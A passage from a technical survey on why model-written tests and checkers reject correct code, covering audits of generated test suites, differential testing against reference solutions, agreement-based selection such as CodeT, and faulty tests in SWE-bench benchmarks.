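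On the hard problems, the four models together wrote 30 correct programs, and their own tests rejected all 30. Only seven programs passed, and all seven were wrong.

A failed suite was also weak evidence that a program was wrong. In the probability model, it divided the odds that the program was correct by at most about 2.1 for any language model on any benchmark, and by only 1.2 for Qwen on LiveCodeBench. Most LiveCodeBench failures came from wrong programs mainly because most of the programs were wrong.

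On HumanEval, wrong expected outputs probably caused nearly all the false rejections. Depending on the model, 38% to 56% of correct programs failed, and that share was always within three percentage points of the model's share of invalid suites. Chen and colleagues don't report checking expected outputs for LiveCodeBench, so illegal inputs, harness faults or problems with several right answers may account for some of the rejections there.

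### Repairing code that worked

A false rejection does more harm when the model then "repairs" the program. Chen and colleagues let each model revise its failed programs for up to two rounds and compared two kinds of feedback. The first stated only that the program was wrong. The second also included the test's input, the expected output, and the program's actual output.

In a third condition, the model saw an input and a record of the variables as the program ran, with no verdict and no expected output. It had to decide for itself whether anything was wrong. The table gives average accuracy over the three benchmarks after two rounds:

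| Model | Before repair | Verdict only | Verdict and expected output | Execution record only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.1% | 71.1% | 70.0% | 71.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.9% | 72.9% | 68.0% | 73.3% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.9% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 62.7% | 61.3% | 58.9% | 63.6% |

Every model did worse when it saw the expected output than when it saw only the verdict. Correct detail should help, but a wrong expected output gives the model a specific wrong answer to aim for.

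On HumanEval, Claude began with 146 correct programs, but its own tests rejected 62 of them. After two rounds in which it could see the expected outputs, 130 programs were correct, a net loss of 16. Claude may also have fixed some of the 14 wrong programs its tests had caught, so it broke between 16 and 30 correct programs.

With the benchmarks' trusted tests, the same procedure improved results on HumanEval and MBPP. So the models could use feedback, and the losses were most likely due to the quality of the tests. Using the execution record avoided most of the losses, but LLaMA's accuracy on MBPP still fell.

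### Failed imports and failed assertions

In *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) traced the failures one by one to see why particular correct programs failed, which the verdicts and repair results don't show. They used two newer models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next ("Flash" below) and gpt-oss-120b.

Usami and colleagues picked 32 HumanEval tasks by a fixed rule before generating anything. Each model attempted each task four times, each time writing a program and at least three tests for it in the same response. The researchers ran each program on its own tests and on HumanEvalPlus, an enlarged version of HumanEval with 22,811 inputs for these 32 tasks. They later repeated this on 32 other tasks.

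The table counts a program as correct if it passed the enlarged benchmark and as wrong if it compiled but did not pass:

| Tasks and model | Programs that compiled | Failed their own tests | Correct programs among those failures | Wrong programs that passed their own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 32, Flash | 123 | 35 | 35 | 4 of 4 |
| First 32, gpt-oss | 128 | 25 | 19 | 9 of 15 |
| Second 32, Flash | 126 | 37 | 28 | 4 of 13 |
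| Second 32, gpt-oss | 127 | 18 | 12 | 9 of 15 |

On the first set of tasks, every Flash program that failed its own tests was correct, and every wrong one passed. In the other three rows, between two thirds and three quarters of the failures came from correct programs. These tasks are easy for both models, which wrote correct programs about nine times in ten, so we should expect a high share of the rejections to be false.

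In the first set, 54 correct programs failed their own tests, 35 from Flash and 19 from gpt-oss. Usami and colleagues replaced each program with the benchmark's reference solution and reran the unchanged tests. The tests still failed in 53 of the 54 cases.

This result makes it very unlikely that a fault in the candidates caused the failures. It does not show that 53 tests had wrong expected outputs, because a broken harness would also fail any program put into it. To separate the two, Usami and colleagues recorded the type of error that stopped each run:

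| What stopped the run | Flash's program | gpt-oss's program | Reference in their place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python could not find a module | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| The script asked Python to exit | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| An assertion failed | 10 | 19 | 28 |
| Nothing, the run completed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 23 module errors came from import lines. If Flash had been testing `top_letter`, its test script might have begun like this:

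```python
from solution import top_letter
```

This line tells Python to load the function from a module called `solution`. But the harness ran the program and the tests together as one script, so no such module existed. Twenty-one of the scripts tried to import from `solution`, one from `your_module` and one from `total_match_module`. The prompt did not give a file name, so Flash had to guess one, and it would be unfair to blame the program or the expected outputs.

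Usami and colleagues tested this explanation by making each program available under the name its tests import. They ran all 23 cases with and without this change, keeping everything else the same. All 23 failed on the import without the change, while 22 of the original programs and 21 of the references passed with it.

The remaining cases show that an import error can hide another problem. Once the import worked, one program and its reference both failed an assertion. In another case, the program passed its tests but the reference failed them. The two must have behaved differently on at least one test input, even though the program had passed the whole enlarged benchmark.

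A small change to the harness thus removed 22 of Flash's 35 false rejections on the first set of tasks. It made no difference to gpt-oss, whose 19 false rejections all came from failed assertions. Comparing the two models' rejection rates without looking at the errors would have made Flash seem much worse than gpt-oss at predicting outputs.

### Which expected outputs were wrong

That left 28 test scripts in which the reference failed an assertion. A script stops at the first failed assertion, so Usami and colleagues checked each assertion separately. They could do this for 127 of the 129 assertions, by running the reference on the test's input and comparing its output with the expected output. The outputs matched in 93 cases and differed in 34, with at least one difference in every script.

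A difference from the reference doesn't always mean that the expected output is wrong. Three of the 34 inputs were illegal, so their tasks don't define a right answer for them. One was a three-by-three grid containing the number 10, for a task that only allows the numbers 1 to 9.

Two more differences came from rounding. One test required the fractional part of 123.000001 to equal exactly $10^{-6}$, but the reference returned 0.0000009999999974752427 because computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. The benchmark's checker allows an error of about one millionth on this task, so it would have accepted either number.

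The other 29 differences remained. In one, the task was to add up the character codes of the capital letters in a text. In "woArBld" the capitals are A and B, with codes 65 and 66, so the answer is 131. The test expected 213 because it also included the code for a capital R, but the r in the text is lowercase. The model had written the expected output as a sum for Python to evaluate, so the arithmetic was correct, but the model had misread the input.

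Some scripts even contradicted themselves. Two of Flash's scripts tested a function that averages a range of whole numbers and returns the rounded result in binary. Each script required the answer for 1 and 2 to be "0b1" in one assertion and "0b10" in another. Rounding 1.5 up or down is debatable, but no deterministic function could pass both assertions. Such a contradiction shows that the test is wrong, even without a reference solution.

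The number 29 is a count of assertions, and it matches the number of original programs that stopped on a failed assertion only by coincidence. The ratio of 29 out of 127 doesn't estimate how often generated tests are wrong in general, because Usami and colleagues only examined scripts that had already rejected a correct program. The 28 scripts came from at most 14 tasks, so several of them probably contain the same mistake. Usami and colleagues did not analyze the failures from the second set of tasks.

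### What the rejections cost

Rejecting a correct program does no harm if another correct one for the same task is accepted. Usami and colleagues therefore simulated a policy that returns the first of the four attempts to pass the filter, or nothing if none passes. Their filter required the program to pass its own tests and the test script to contain at least three distinct assertions about the function.

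| Tasks and model | Solved with the first program that compiles | Solved with the filter | Filter returned nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 32, Flash | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| First 32, gpt-oss | 28 | 24 | 5 |
| Second 32, Flash | 29 | 29 | 1 |
| Second 32, gpt-oss | 28 | 27 | 2 |

The filter did not replace a wrong program with a correct one in any of these four comparisons. Where it reduced the number of wrong answers, it did so by returning no program. The order of the attempts slightly affects the results, so Usami and colleagues also averaged over all 24 possible orders. On average, the filter gained three quarters of a task for Flash on the second set and lost between one and almost four tasks in the other rows.

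Fixing the imports let 20 more correct Flash programs through the filter on the first set of tasks, but the number of solved tasks stayed at 29 because all 20 belonged to tasks where the filter had already let through only correct programs. With a single attempt per task, each of those rejections would have left a task unsolved.

### Wrong programs that passed

The filter also accepted some wrong programs. On the first set of tasks, 4 of the 80 accepted programs from Flash and 7 of the 100 from gpt-oss failed the enlarged benchmark. On the second set, 4 of 83 and 9 of 107 failed. These rates are about 5% to 8%, but the true rates are uncertain because the failures come from only a few tasks. The upper ends of the 95% intervals range from 13% to 18%. In the older audit by Chen and colleagues, 4% to 19% of accepted programs were wrong, depending on the model and the benchmark.

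All 24 of the wrong programs that passed the filter had also passed the original HumanEval tests, so their faults were not obvious. Some may not be faults at all. Flash's four on the first set came from one task, which involves picking out odd integers from a list. One of these programs treated 1.0 and 3.0 as integers, as did its own tests, but the reference does not treat numbers written with a decimal point as integers. A person might agree with either, and Usami and colleagues do not call every such disagreement a real defect.

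On the second set, seven of the 13 wrong programs failed on the one-letter text "I", returning 1 where the reference returned 0. Two others timed out when Usami and colleagues gave them very large numbers. Three short tests written alongside the program are unlikely to include inputs like these.

### A reference that was wrong

The procedure depends on a correct reference, and one reference was wrong. Usami and colleagues had first planned to use a different second set of tasks. Before generating any programs, they ran the benchmark's references on its tests, and the reference for task 32 of HumanEval failed on seven of 788 added inputs.

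The task is to find a number at which a given polynomial equals zero. For one input, the reference returned about 0.049, but the polynomial's value there is about −143. A test that took its expected output from this reference would have rejected a program that found the correct root. Usami and colleagues confirmed all seven errors with a separate high-precision calculation. They had decided in advance not to replace a task because it was inconvenient, so they abandoned that set of tasks and drew a new one from the remaining 100.

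The references for the other 163 tasks passed, but this offers limited reassurance because most of the benchmark's expected outputs come from the references, and a program will nearly always reproduce its own earlier output. The polynomial task was different because a checker can substitute the answer into the polynomial and test whether the result is close to zero.

### When the checker has a different author

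In both audits, the model that wrote the program also wrote its tests. Chen and colleagues asked for tests from the problem statement, and Usami and colleagues asked for the program and tests in one response. Neither result therefore measures how often a separate judge would reject correct code. A judge that makes different mistakes might catch errors that the model repeats in its own tests. But a model that has just solved a problem correctly is well placed to predict the outputs, so a judge that finds the problem harder could reject more correct programs.

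Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring a separate judge in *VerifierBench*. They gave an AI agent the same instructions and environment a solver would get and had it write a checker, a program that accepts or rejects any proposed solution. They then ran the checker on solutions the agent had never seen. The 222 tasks include fixing code and operating a simulated customer-service system. Of the 4,993 test solutions, 1,566 are valid and 3,427 are invalid.

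All 19 models wrote checkers that recognised invalid solutions more reliably than valid ones. Averaged over tasks, the checkers rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. Checkers written by GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 19 models overall, rejected 95% of the invalid solutions and accepted 67% of the valid ones. The 47 code-fixing tasks had 190 valid solutions and 444 invalid ones, and the checkers accepted 40% of the valid ones on average. Some of the rest got no verdict because the checker was missing or crashed, so not all of them were false rejections.

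The false rejections clustered even more strongly than in the test suites. For the nine models on which Yin and colleagues had detailed records, checkers that rejected every solution to their task caused 88% to 96% of the false rejections. Such a judge is useless on the tasks where it goes wrong, but it could look strict and reliable because it catches a high proportion of invalid solutions.

To find out why, Yin and colleagues read 16 of the faulty checkers. All 16 added a condition that was not in the task. One checker, for a shopping task, had to identify three office products, but its keyword list omitted headphones, so it counted only two and rejected all nine valid solutions. This is like requiring "i" for "mississippi" when "s" is equally correct.

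The agents had tried their checkers on their own solutions, but for eight of the 16 checkers, those solutions all happened to satisfy the extra condition. For a bug in the web framework Django, one agent tested its checker with a fix to `query.py`, so it never discovered that the checker would reject a valid fix in another file. The other eight agents submitted their checkers without having seen them accept any solution. Yin and colleagues chose the 16 to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each pattern is.

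The overall percentages need similar care, because they depend on which solutions the checkers judged. Yin and colleagues built 1,344 of the 1,566 valid solutions as variations on a known one, to test whether a checker would accept more than one way of doing the task. Ordinary candidates might vary less. Writing a checker also differs from predicting the output for a chosen input, because a checker has to define in general what makes a solution acceptable.

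When a judge ranks several fixes for the same bug, the worst tests fail the correct fix and pass a wrong one. Researchers call such tests toxic. The "bookkeeper" test that expects "o" is toxic because the correct program fails it and the longest-run program passes it.

Yin and colleagues also had to audit the graders they relied on for right answers. They started with 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and dropped 45 after confirming faults in the original materials. In 35 of those 45, the original grader had counted skipped tests as passes.

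## Experiments with reference solutions

A judge with a reference solution no longer has to predict any outputs, because a trusted program computes them. The judge only supplies inputs. Testing the candidate against the reference is a form of differential testing, and it takes four steps:

1. The judge chooses an input, such as "bookkeeper", and checks that the task allows it.
2. The harness runs the reference on that input and records the output, "e".
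3. The harness runs the candidate on the same input, with the same settings.
4. If the two outputs differ, the difference counts against the candidate.

A correct candidate returns "e" and passes, while the longest-run program returns "o" and fails. The judge's test gave the opposite verdicts because the judge had miscounted and expected "o".

The check in the first step still matters, because two correct programs may behave differently on an illegal input such as the empty word.

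### Running the reference on a failing test

A reference also helps when the judge has already written its own expected outputs and a candidate has failed one. The harness runs the reference on the same input, which gives three outputs to compare:

| Input | Judge expected | Candidate returned | Reference returned | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "banana" | "a" | "b" | "a" | The candidate |
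| "bookkeeper" | "o" | "e" | "e" | The expected output |
| "bookkeeper" | "o" | "b" | "e" | Both |
| "" (empty) | "" | crash | crash | The input |
| "mississippi" | "i" | "s" | "i" | The comparison |

If the reference and the candidate both crash, the harness could also be at fault, and the error message usually shows whether the problem is in the harness or the test. Usami and colleagues used this kind of substitution to trace their 54 false rejections.

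For both "banana" and "mississippi", the reference matches the expected output and the candidate does not. The candidate's answer is wrong for "banana" ("b") but correct for "mississippi" ("s"). So a match with the reference shows that the expected output is correct, but it proves the candidate wrong only if the input has just one right answer.

### Slow programs as references

A reference solution doesn't have to meet the time limit. Many contest problems are hard only because the obvious solution takes too long, so a model that can't write a fast solution may still be able to write a slow one. In *ALGO*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with an early version of ChatGPT that could run code. They asked it for a solution that tries every possibility and, separately, for one that meets the time limit. They counted any program that gave correct answers as a success, however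 slow.

| Kind of solution requested | LeetCode | CodeContests | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 88.5% | 72.0% | 70.1% |
| Efficient | 41.2% | 7.9% | 72.5% |

Exhaustive search helped a lot on the two sets of algorithm problems, including CodeContests, a collection of competition tasks. It made no real difference on HumanEval, where solving a problem means following a description.

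One of their LeetCode problems shows how such a reference works. A mechanic of rank $r$ needs $r n^2$ minutes to repair $n$ cars, all the mechanics work at once, and the program must return the shortest time in which they can repair every car. With two mechanics, of ranks 1 and 4, and four cars, the reference tries five ways of sharing the work:

| Cars for rank 1 | Cars for rank 4 | Minutes for each | All cars ready after |
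|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 16 and 0 | 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 and 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 and 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 and 36 | 36 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 and 64 | 64 |

The reference returns 9. A candidate that shares the cars equally returns 16 and fails. We don't have to trust the reference here, because anyone can check that giving three cars to one mechanic and one to the other takes nine minutes, so 16 can't be the minimum.

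Four mechanics can share ten cars in 286 ways, which a computer checks instantly. Ten mechanics can share 100 cars in about 4.3 trillion ways. Zhang and colleagues therefore limited each input variable to a length of ten and skipped any input on which the reference ran out of time. The resulting tests can miss a candidate that fails only on large numbers, or one that is correct but far too slow.

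They then used the tests to choose one of 20 candidate programs for each CodeContests problem. With tests based on the reference, they chose a correct program for 12.0% of problems, compared with 6.8% with tests that ChatGPT wrote directly and 4.4% with the examples in the problem statement. The tests differed in their inputs as well as their expected outputs, so the reference may not account for all of the improvement. The percentages are low because the models date from 2023.

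On the 35 LeetCode problems, using the reference instead of the problem's own examples raised agreement with the site's verdicts slightly, from 68.6% to 74.3%. If each problem contributed one verdict, that is a rise from 24 matching verdicts to 26. The reference was right on 31 of the 35 problems, so some of the wrong verdicts probably came from small inputs that failed to expose a bug.

Separately predicted outputs can each be wrong, whereas a correct reference solution makes every test in the suite valid, as long as the inputs are legal and have one right answer. On the LeetCode problems, using a reference would produce valid suites about 88% of the time, however many tests the judge ran. But a wrong reference can invalidate many tests at once, just as a judge's misreading can.

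### Human-written references and output checkers

Old contest problems already have human-written solutions. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) collected problems from 13 contest sites, along with up to eight human-written programs for each. GPT-4o wrote the inputs, or small programs to generate them, and a validator to remove illegal ones. The researchers then ran the human programs on every input. If two programs agreed on more than 90% of the inputs, the researchers built test cases from the outputs on which the two agreed.

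Plain text comparison was enough to decide whether outputs agreed on about three quarters of the problems. The other 25.4% needed an output checker, which GPT-4o also wrote. For `top_letter`, a checker could look like this:

```python
def acceptable(word, answer):
    return answer in set(word) and all(
        word.count(answer) >= word.count(other) for other in word)
```

This check accepts both "i" and "s" for "mississippi" without using a reference output. Some checkers in HARDTESTGEN work the same way. For example, one task requires two different numbers in a given range, one of which divides the other, and the checker confirms that the candidate's pair has those properties.

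Other tasks need both a reference and a checker. For example, a task might ask for a direction for each edge of a graph so that no path leads back to its start, or for "NO" if that is impossible. The reference output shows whether a solution exists. If one does, the checker examines the candidate's graph instead of comparing it with the reference's.

Leaving out the checker causes false rejections. One AtCoder problem asks for the result of a division and allows an error of up to a thousandth. A candidate program printed the result to ten decimal places and passed the site's official tests. It failed the tests in TACO, an earlier dataset, because TACO compared its output with the expected answer as text. HARDTESTGEN's checker allowed for the tolerance and accepted the program.

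He and colleagues compared their tests with those of TACO and CodeContests. They used 1,253 problems with ten programs per problem from each of three models, and another 800 problems with ten human submissions each. They used official tests or the contest sites' verdicts to determine which programs were correct. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, so it falls with every false acceptance. Recall is the share of correct programs that the tests accept, so it falls with every false rejection.

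| Programs written by | TACO: precision / recall | CodeContests: precision / recall | HARDTESTGEN: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0% / 79.0% | 51.6% / 86.0% | 79.2% / 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.2% / 78.9% | 61.8% / 89.6% | 81.5% / 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% / 75.4% | 84.7% / 89.0% | 93.2% / 96.5% |
| People | 81.5% / 80.8% | 77.9% / 86.3% | 79.1% / 93.0% |

HARDTESTGEN's tests rejected between 3.5% and 8.3% of the correct programs, while TACO's rejected between 19% and 25%. TACO's tests had slightly better precision on human submissions. Each figure is a plain average over four levels of difficulty, so it doesn't show how much precision falls on harder problems. At the hardest level, 44% of the Qwen 7B programs that passed HARDTESTGEN's tests were wrong.

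For part of the comparison, He and colleagues submitted model-written programs to the site Codeforces for a verdict. They sampled half of the programs where the three sets of tests disagreed, but 5% of the problems where they agreed. They describe no correction for this in their protocol, so the comparison between datasets is more reliable than the exact rates. Precision and recall also don't give the share of rejections that were false.

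A judge tends to predict wrong outputs for the inputs that expose bugs. When a reference solution supplies the outputs, the judge can choose difficult inputs with little loss of recall. He and colleagues started with GPT-4o's simple hand-made inputs and added the large and tricky ones. For Qwen 7B, precision rose from 42.4% to 79.2% and recall fell from 92.3% to 91.7%. Average recall did not fall by as much as two points in any of the four groups.

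For problems without human solutions, He and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write an exhaustive-search reference for ten small but awkward inputs. To catch slow programs, they added one input of the maximum size and passed any program that finished in time, whatever its output. On 165 AtCoder problems, these tests accepted 17.7% of wrong programs and rejected 2.2% of correct ones. Another method, in which a model wrote complete tests and any that a stronger model's solution failed were dropped, accepted 32.5% of wrong programs and rejected 2.6% of correct ones. The exhaustive-search reference therefore mainly reduced false acceptances.

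### One reference or a panel

Asking for a second opinion from another program can expose faults that a single reference hides. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, separate three ways of checking a generated test:

- Compare the model's expected output with the output on which a panel of accepted programs agrees.
- Run one accepted program, discard the model's expected output and use the program's output instead.
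- Run every accepted program and keep the test only if they all finish and agree.

The main experiment covered 114 tasks, each with three accepted programs, meaning programs that had passed a contest site's own tests. Two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, wrote up to three tests per attempt. A later experiment used 138 other tasks.

| Check | What happened to the tests |
|---|---|
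| Model's own output | 27.8% (Qwen2.5) and 50.1% (Qwen3.5) matched the panel |
| One accepted program | Every input on which the program finished became a test |
| Panel of three | 93.4% to 97.4% of tests from one program survived |

These percentages can't be ranked against each other. The rates for the models' own outputs come from the 114 tasks and include only inputs on which the whole panel agreed. The survival rates come from the 138 tasks and cover only tests already selected using one program. When choosing those tasks, Liang and colleagues also excluded 45 of an original 200 because accepted programs gave different outputs, which would tend to make the panel appear to agree more often.

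The check with one program has no confirmation rate of its own, because the program's output always matches itself. The check protects against a wrong prediction but not against an illegal input.

The tests that the panel removes can affect results out of proportion to their number. In the main experiment, Liang and colleagues altered the models' inputs by simple mechanical rules and kept up to three tests that together failed the most wrong programs. They measured the share of other wrong programs that those tests caught. With one reference as the judge, altering the inputs seemed to raise this share by 11.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5 and 12.6 for Qwen3.5. After the panel removed the tests on which accepted programs disagreed, the gains were only 2.1 and 2.2 points.

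Much of this is due to the selection rule. Many wrong programs differ from the reference on illegal inputs, so picking tests by how many programs they fail tends to favor those inputs. Adding a second accepted program was enough to reduce the apparent gains to 3.6 and 4.0 points. After the audit, tests the model wrote from scratch caught 23.6% and 21.1% of wrong programs, compared with 12.7% and 15.1% for altered versions of old tests.

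### Why agreement is not proof

To find out what disagreement on the panel meant, Liang and colleagues had two doctoral students in software engineering review 300 of the inputs the panel had rejected. The students saw the task and the input but not how any program had behaved. Both students considered 94.4% of the inputs illegal and 3.6% legal, with the percentages weighted for how the sample was drawn.

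The 94.4% figure applies mostly to mechanically altered inputs. Among inputs that the models wrote from scratch in repeated attempts, both students considered 27.9% legal. That estimate is based on only 50 inputs, but writing new inputs is closer to what a judge does. When accepted programs disagree on such an input, it may well be a difficult legal case that one of them handles badly or too slowly, and dropping it would then discard a useful test.

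In the whole sample, the students agreed that 18 inputs were legal. The outputs they worked out by hand supported the original reference in 13 cases and another accepted program in one. The remaining four cases were unclear.

The students reviewed only disagreements, so their work doesn't measure how often a panel agrees on a wrong answer. If three programs each failed independently on 5% of inputs, all three would fail on about one input in 8,000. But accepted programs have all passed the same contest tests, so any remaining bugs are ones those tests miss, and several programmers can easily overlook the same case.

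A panel can also agree on the answer to an illegal input. One of He and colleagues' published examples gives two numbers, each at most 500 million, and asks whether repeated multiplication by 2 or 3 can turn the first into the second. The model's validator checks the limit only for the first number, and its input generator often keeps multiplying until the second number exceeds the limit. Ordinary correct programs still count the multiplications correctly, so the reference solutions would agree and the illegal test would stay in the suite. A correct program that precomputes answers only up to the stated limit could then fail.

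Agreement is also weak evidence when a task allows several answers, since three programs may all return "i" for "mississippi". Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by studying only tasks with exact outputs.

### Curated tests that reject correct code

A test can agree with its reference and still be too strict. The best evidence comes from benchmarks whose tests were written by software developers rather than a judge. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a reported problem with the developers' fix and the tests that came with it. The fix serves as the reference and passes all of these tests, so running it on a test that a candidate failed would always lead to the conclusion that the candidate is wrong, even if the test is too strict.

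Experienced engineers had already reviewed 1,699 tasks to select those 500, partly to remove unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

| Main fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
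|---|---|
| Tests required particular implementation details | 35.5% |
| Tests required functions that the task did not mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

A strong model often failed the 138 tasks, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500, and the other 362 may contain more such tasks.

One task is to make a diagram tool display type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by that name. A correct solution that gives the function a different name fails with an import error before any test runs. Another task comes from a change that fixed three problems in the mathematics library SymPy. The task statement describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

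Over-strict tests can also make a pass misleading. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. A model that has seen the original fix can pass such a test, while an equally good program written without seeing the fix fails.

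OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing its 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks for two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents examined the tasks under a researcher who made the final decision, and 200 were found to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In the second, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

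Some of these tasks accept incomplete fixes, rather than reject correct code, because their tests check too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. That leaves roughly 23% to 25% of tasks with other main faults, such as over-strict tests or misleading instructions. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about one person's audit of the full set, puts the share of tasks that are unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests at 15% to 24%.

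These rates don't apply to judges, which usually write tests for a stated task rather than a particular fix. But a judge that bases its tests on a reference solution can make the same mistake by treating the reference's function names, error messages or order of results as requirements.

### When the reference is missing or wrong

Most new tasks have no reference solution, because a person who already has a correct program seldom needs another, except a faster version or one in a different language. Even among the 47,000 contest problems that He and colleagues collected, only 68% came with at least one solution. Without a trusted program, a judge can ask a model to write one, or compare the candidates' outputs and take the majority output.

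A reference written by a model may share the candidate's misreading of the task. If both look for the longest unbroken run, they agree on "o" for "bookkeeper", and the correct program fails. Exhaustive search makes the algorithm easier to write but doesn't make the task statement easier to understand, which fits with the finding that it gave no advantage on HumanEval.

Indirect evidence suggests that models misread tasks in similar ways. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Specifications Conflict*, gave several models two contradictory descriptions of the same mathematical task and recorded which one each answer followed. Overall, the answers followed a formal description over ordinary prose 87% of the time, and prose over a set of examples 78% of the time. A model writing a reference and a model writing a candidate might therefore resolve a contradiction in the same way, and their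 programs would agree.

The experiment did not include reference programs, so it makes a shared misreading plausible but doesn't measure how often one occurs. When examples conflicted with prose, GPT-5.4-nano followed the examples 56% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B only 3%, so taking the reference from a different model might expose some misreadings. Running the reference on the task's worked examples, as Zhang and colleagues did, is a more direct safeguard because it doesn't depend on how closely the model followed them.

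Human-written references can be wrong too, as the faulty polynomial solution in HumanEval showed. He et al. report that for 6.6% of the 32,500 problems they attempted, every program they had collected as correct was wrong. Some of those programs came from datasets whose tests missed mistakes. When the reference is wrong, differential testing rejects a correct candidate on exactly the inputs where the reference fails. If an answer is easy to verify, like the nine minutes in the mechanics problem, checking it directly can show which program is wrong.

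## Experiments with agreement among candidates and tests

A judge without a reference solution may still have dozens of candidates for the same task. Any one of them may be wrong, but if most return "e" for "bookkeeper", a test that expects "o" looks doubtful.

The judge can turn agreement into a vote in two ways. It can keep its expected outputs and look for programs and tests that support each other, or it can keep only the inputs and let the candidates vote on the output for each one.

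### Programs and tests that support each other

CodeT keeps the expected outputs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CODET*, had the same model write the programs and the tests for each problem. (This is a third group led by a Chen, separate from those behind B4 and the self-debugging audit.) CodeT then works as follows:

1. Run every program on every test.
2. Group the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
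3. Score each group by multiplying its number of programs by the number of tests they pass.
4. Return any program from the group with the highest score.

The method relies on wrong programs being wrong in different ways, so that they rarely form a large group. A shared misreading breaks that assumption. Suppose a judge has six candidates for the `top_letter` task. Two are correct, and four look for the longest unbroken run. The judge writes eight tests and gets only "bookkeeper" wrong:

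| Test | Two correct programs | Four longest-run programs |
|---|---|---|
| "aab" → "a" | pass | pass |
| "hello" → "l" | pass | pass |
| "apple" → "p" | pass | pass |
| "banana" → "a" | pass | fail |
| "papaya" → "a" | pass | fail |
| "pajamas" → "a" | pass | fail |
| "tomorrow" → "o" | pass | fail |
| "bookkeeper" → "o" (wrong) | fail | pass |
| **Tests passed** | **7** | **4** |
| **Programs × tests** | **14** | **16** |

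The wrong group wins by 16 to 14, although its programs fail half the tests. If only passed tests counted, a correct program would win by seven to four.

Chen and colleagues' experiments used a milder version of the rule, which takes the square root of the number of programs. The correct group then scores $\sqrt{2}\times 7\approx 9.9$ and the wrong one $\sqrt{4}\times 4=8$, so CodeT gets this example right. At least seven programs would have to share the misreading for the wrong group to score higher.

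The square root did not always help. One real problem asks whether the length of a text is a prime number. Twenty programs wrongly treated 1 as prime and passed 205 tests, while nine correct programs passed 222. The wrong group scored about 917 and the correct group 666. Ranking these two groups by pass count alone would again have put the correct one first.

On another problem, choosing the program that passed the most tests would have picked a wrong one. The task was to report whether a bank balance ever drops below zero. Six wrong programs checked only whether there was a withdrawal, and they passed 255 tests. The 79 correct programs passed 248 tests, and CodeT chose them because there were so many more of them than wrong programs.

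Chen and colleagues compared the rules on HumanEval, with 100 programs and up to 500 tests per problem. They used three versions of Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, and removed the worked examples from the task statements. The table shows how often each method returned a correct program:

| Model | A single program | Largest group | Most tests passed | CodeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-001 | 33.5% | 41.2% | 29.9% | 44.5% |
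| code-davinci-001 | 39.0% | 44.4% | 35.0% | 50.2% |
| code-davinci-002 | 47.0% | 55.9% | 58.4% | 65.8% |

With the two weaker models, choosing the program that passed the most tests was worse than generating one program and using no tests. Among 100 candidates, there is a good chance that some wrong program happens to match many wrong tests, a weakness that the work on B4 later proved.

Better tests also helped when the programs stayed the same. When CodeT chose among programs written by an older model, CodeGen, its choice was correct 36.7% of the time with CodeGen's own tests and 47.7% with tests from code-davinci-002.

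For 53 of the 164 problems, code-cushman-001 wrote at least one correct program but CodeT ranked another group first. Chen and colleagues attribute about a fifth of these cases to ambiguous task statements, missed corner cases and missing imports. They attribute the rest to the model misunderstanding the task, which can produce wrong programs and wrong tests that agree. In one example, 16 wrong programs passed 102 tests and seven correct ones passed 96, so any rule that rewards higher counts would have ranked the wrong group first.

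### Diluting the wrong tests

A wrong test hardly affects the ranking if nearly every candidate fails it. *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* relies on this effect. CodeRM-8B, a small model trained for the paper, writes many unit tests for each problem, and the candidate that passes the most is chosen. Each unit test is a set of test cases, and a program must pass every case to pass the test.

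The paper also reports false rejections and false acceptances directly, which is rare in this line of work. The measurements use HumanEval Plus (the enlarged HumanEval) and programs written by Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares the verdict of a single set of test cases with the combined verdict of 100 sets:

| Test writer | False rejections: one set | 100 sets | False acceptances: one set | 100 sets |
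|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.1% | 30.6% | 13.7% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 34.5% | 26.0% | 11.1% | 17.2% |
| CodeRM-8B | 38.6% | 22.7% | 11.2% | 16.5% |

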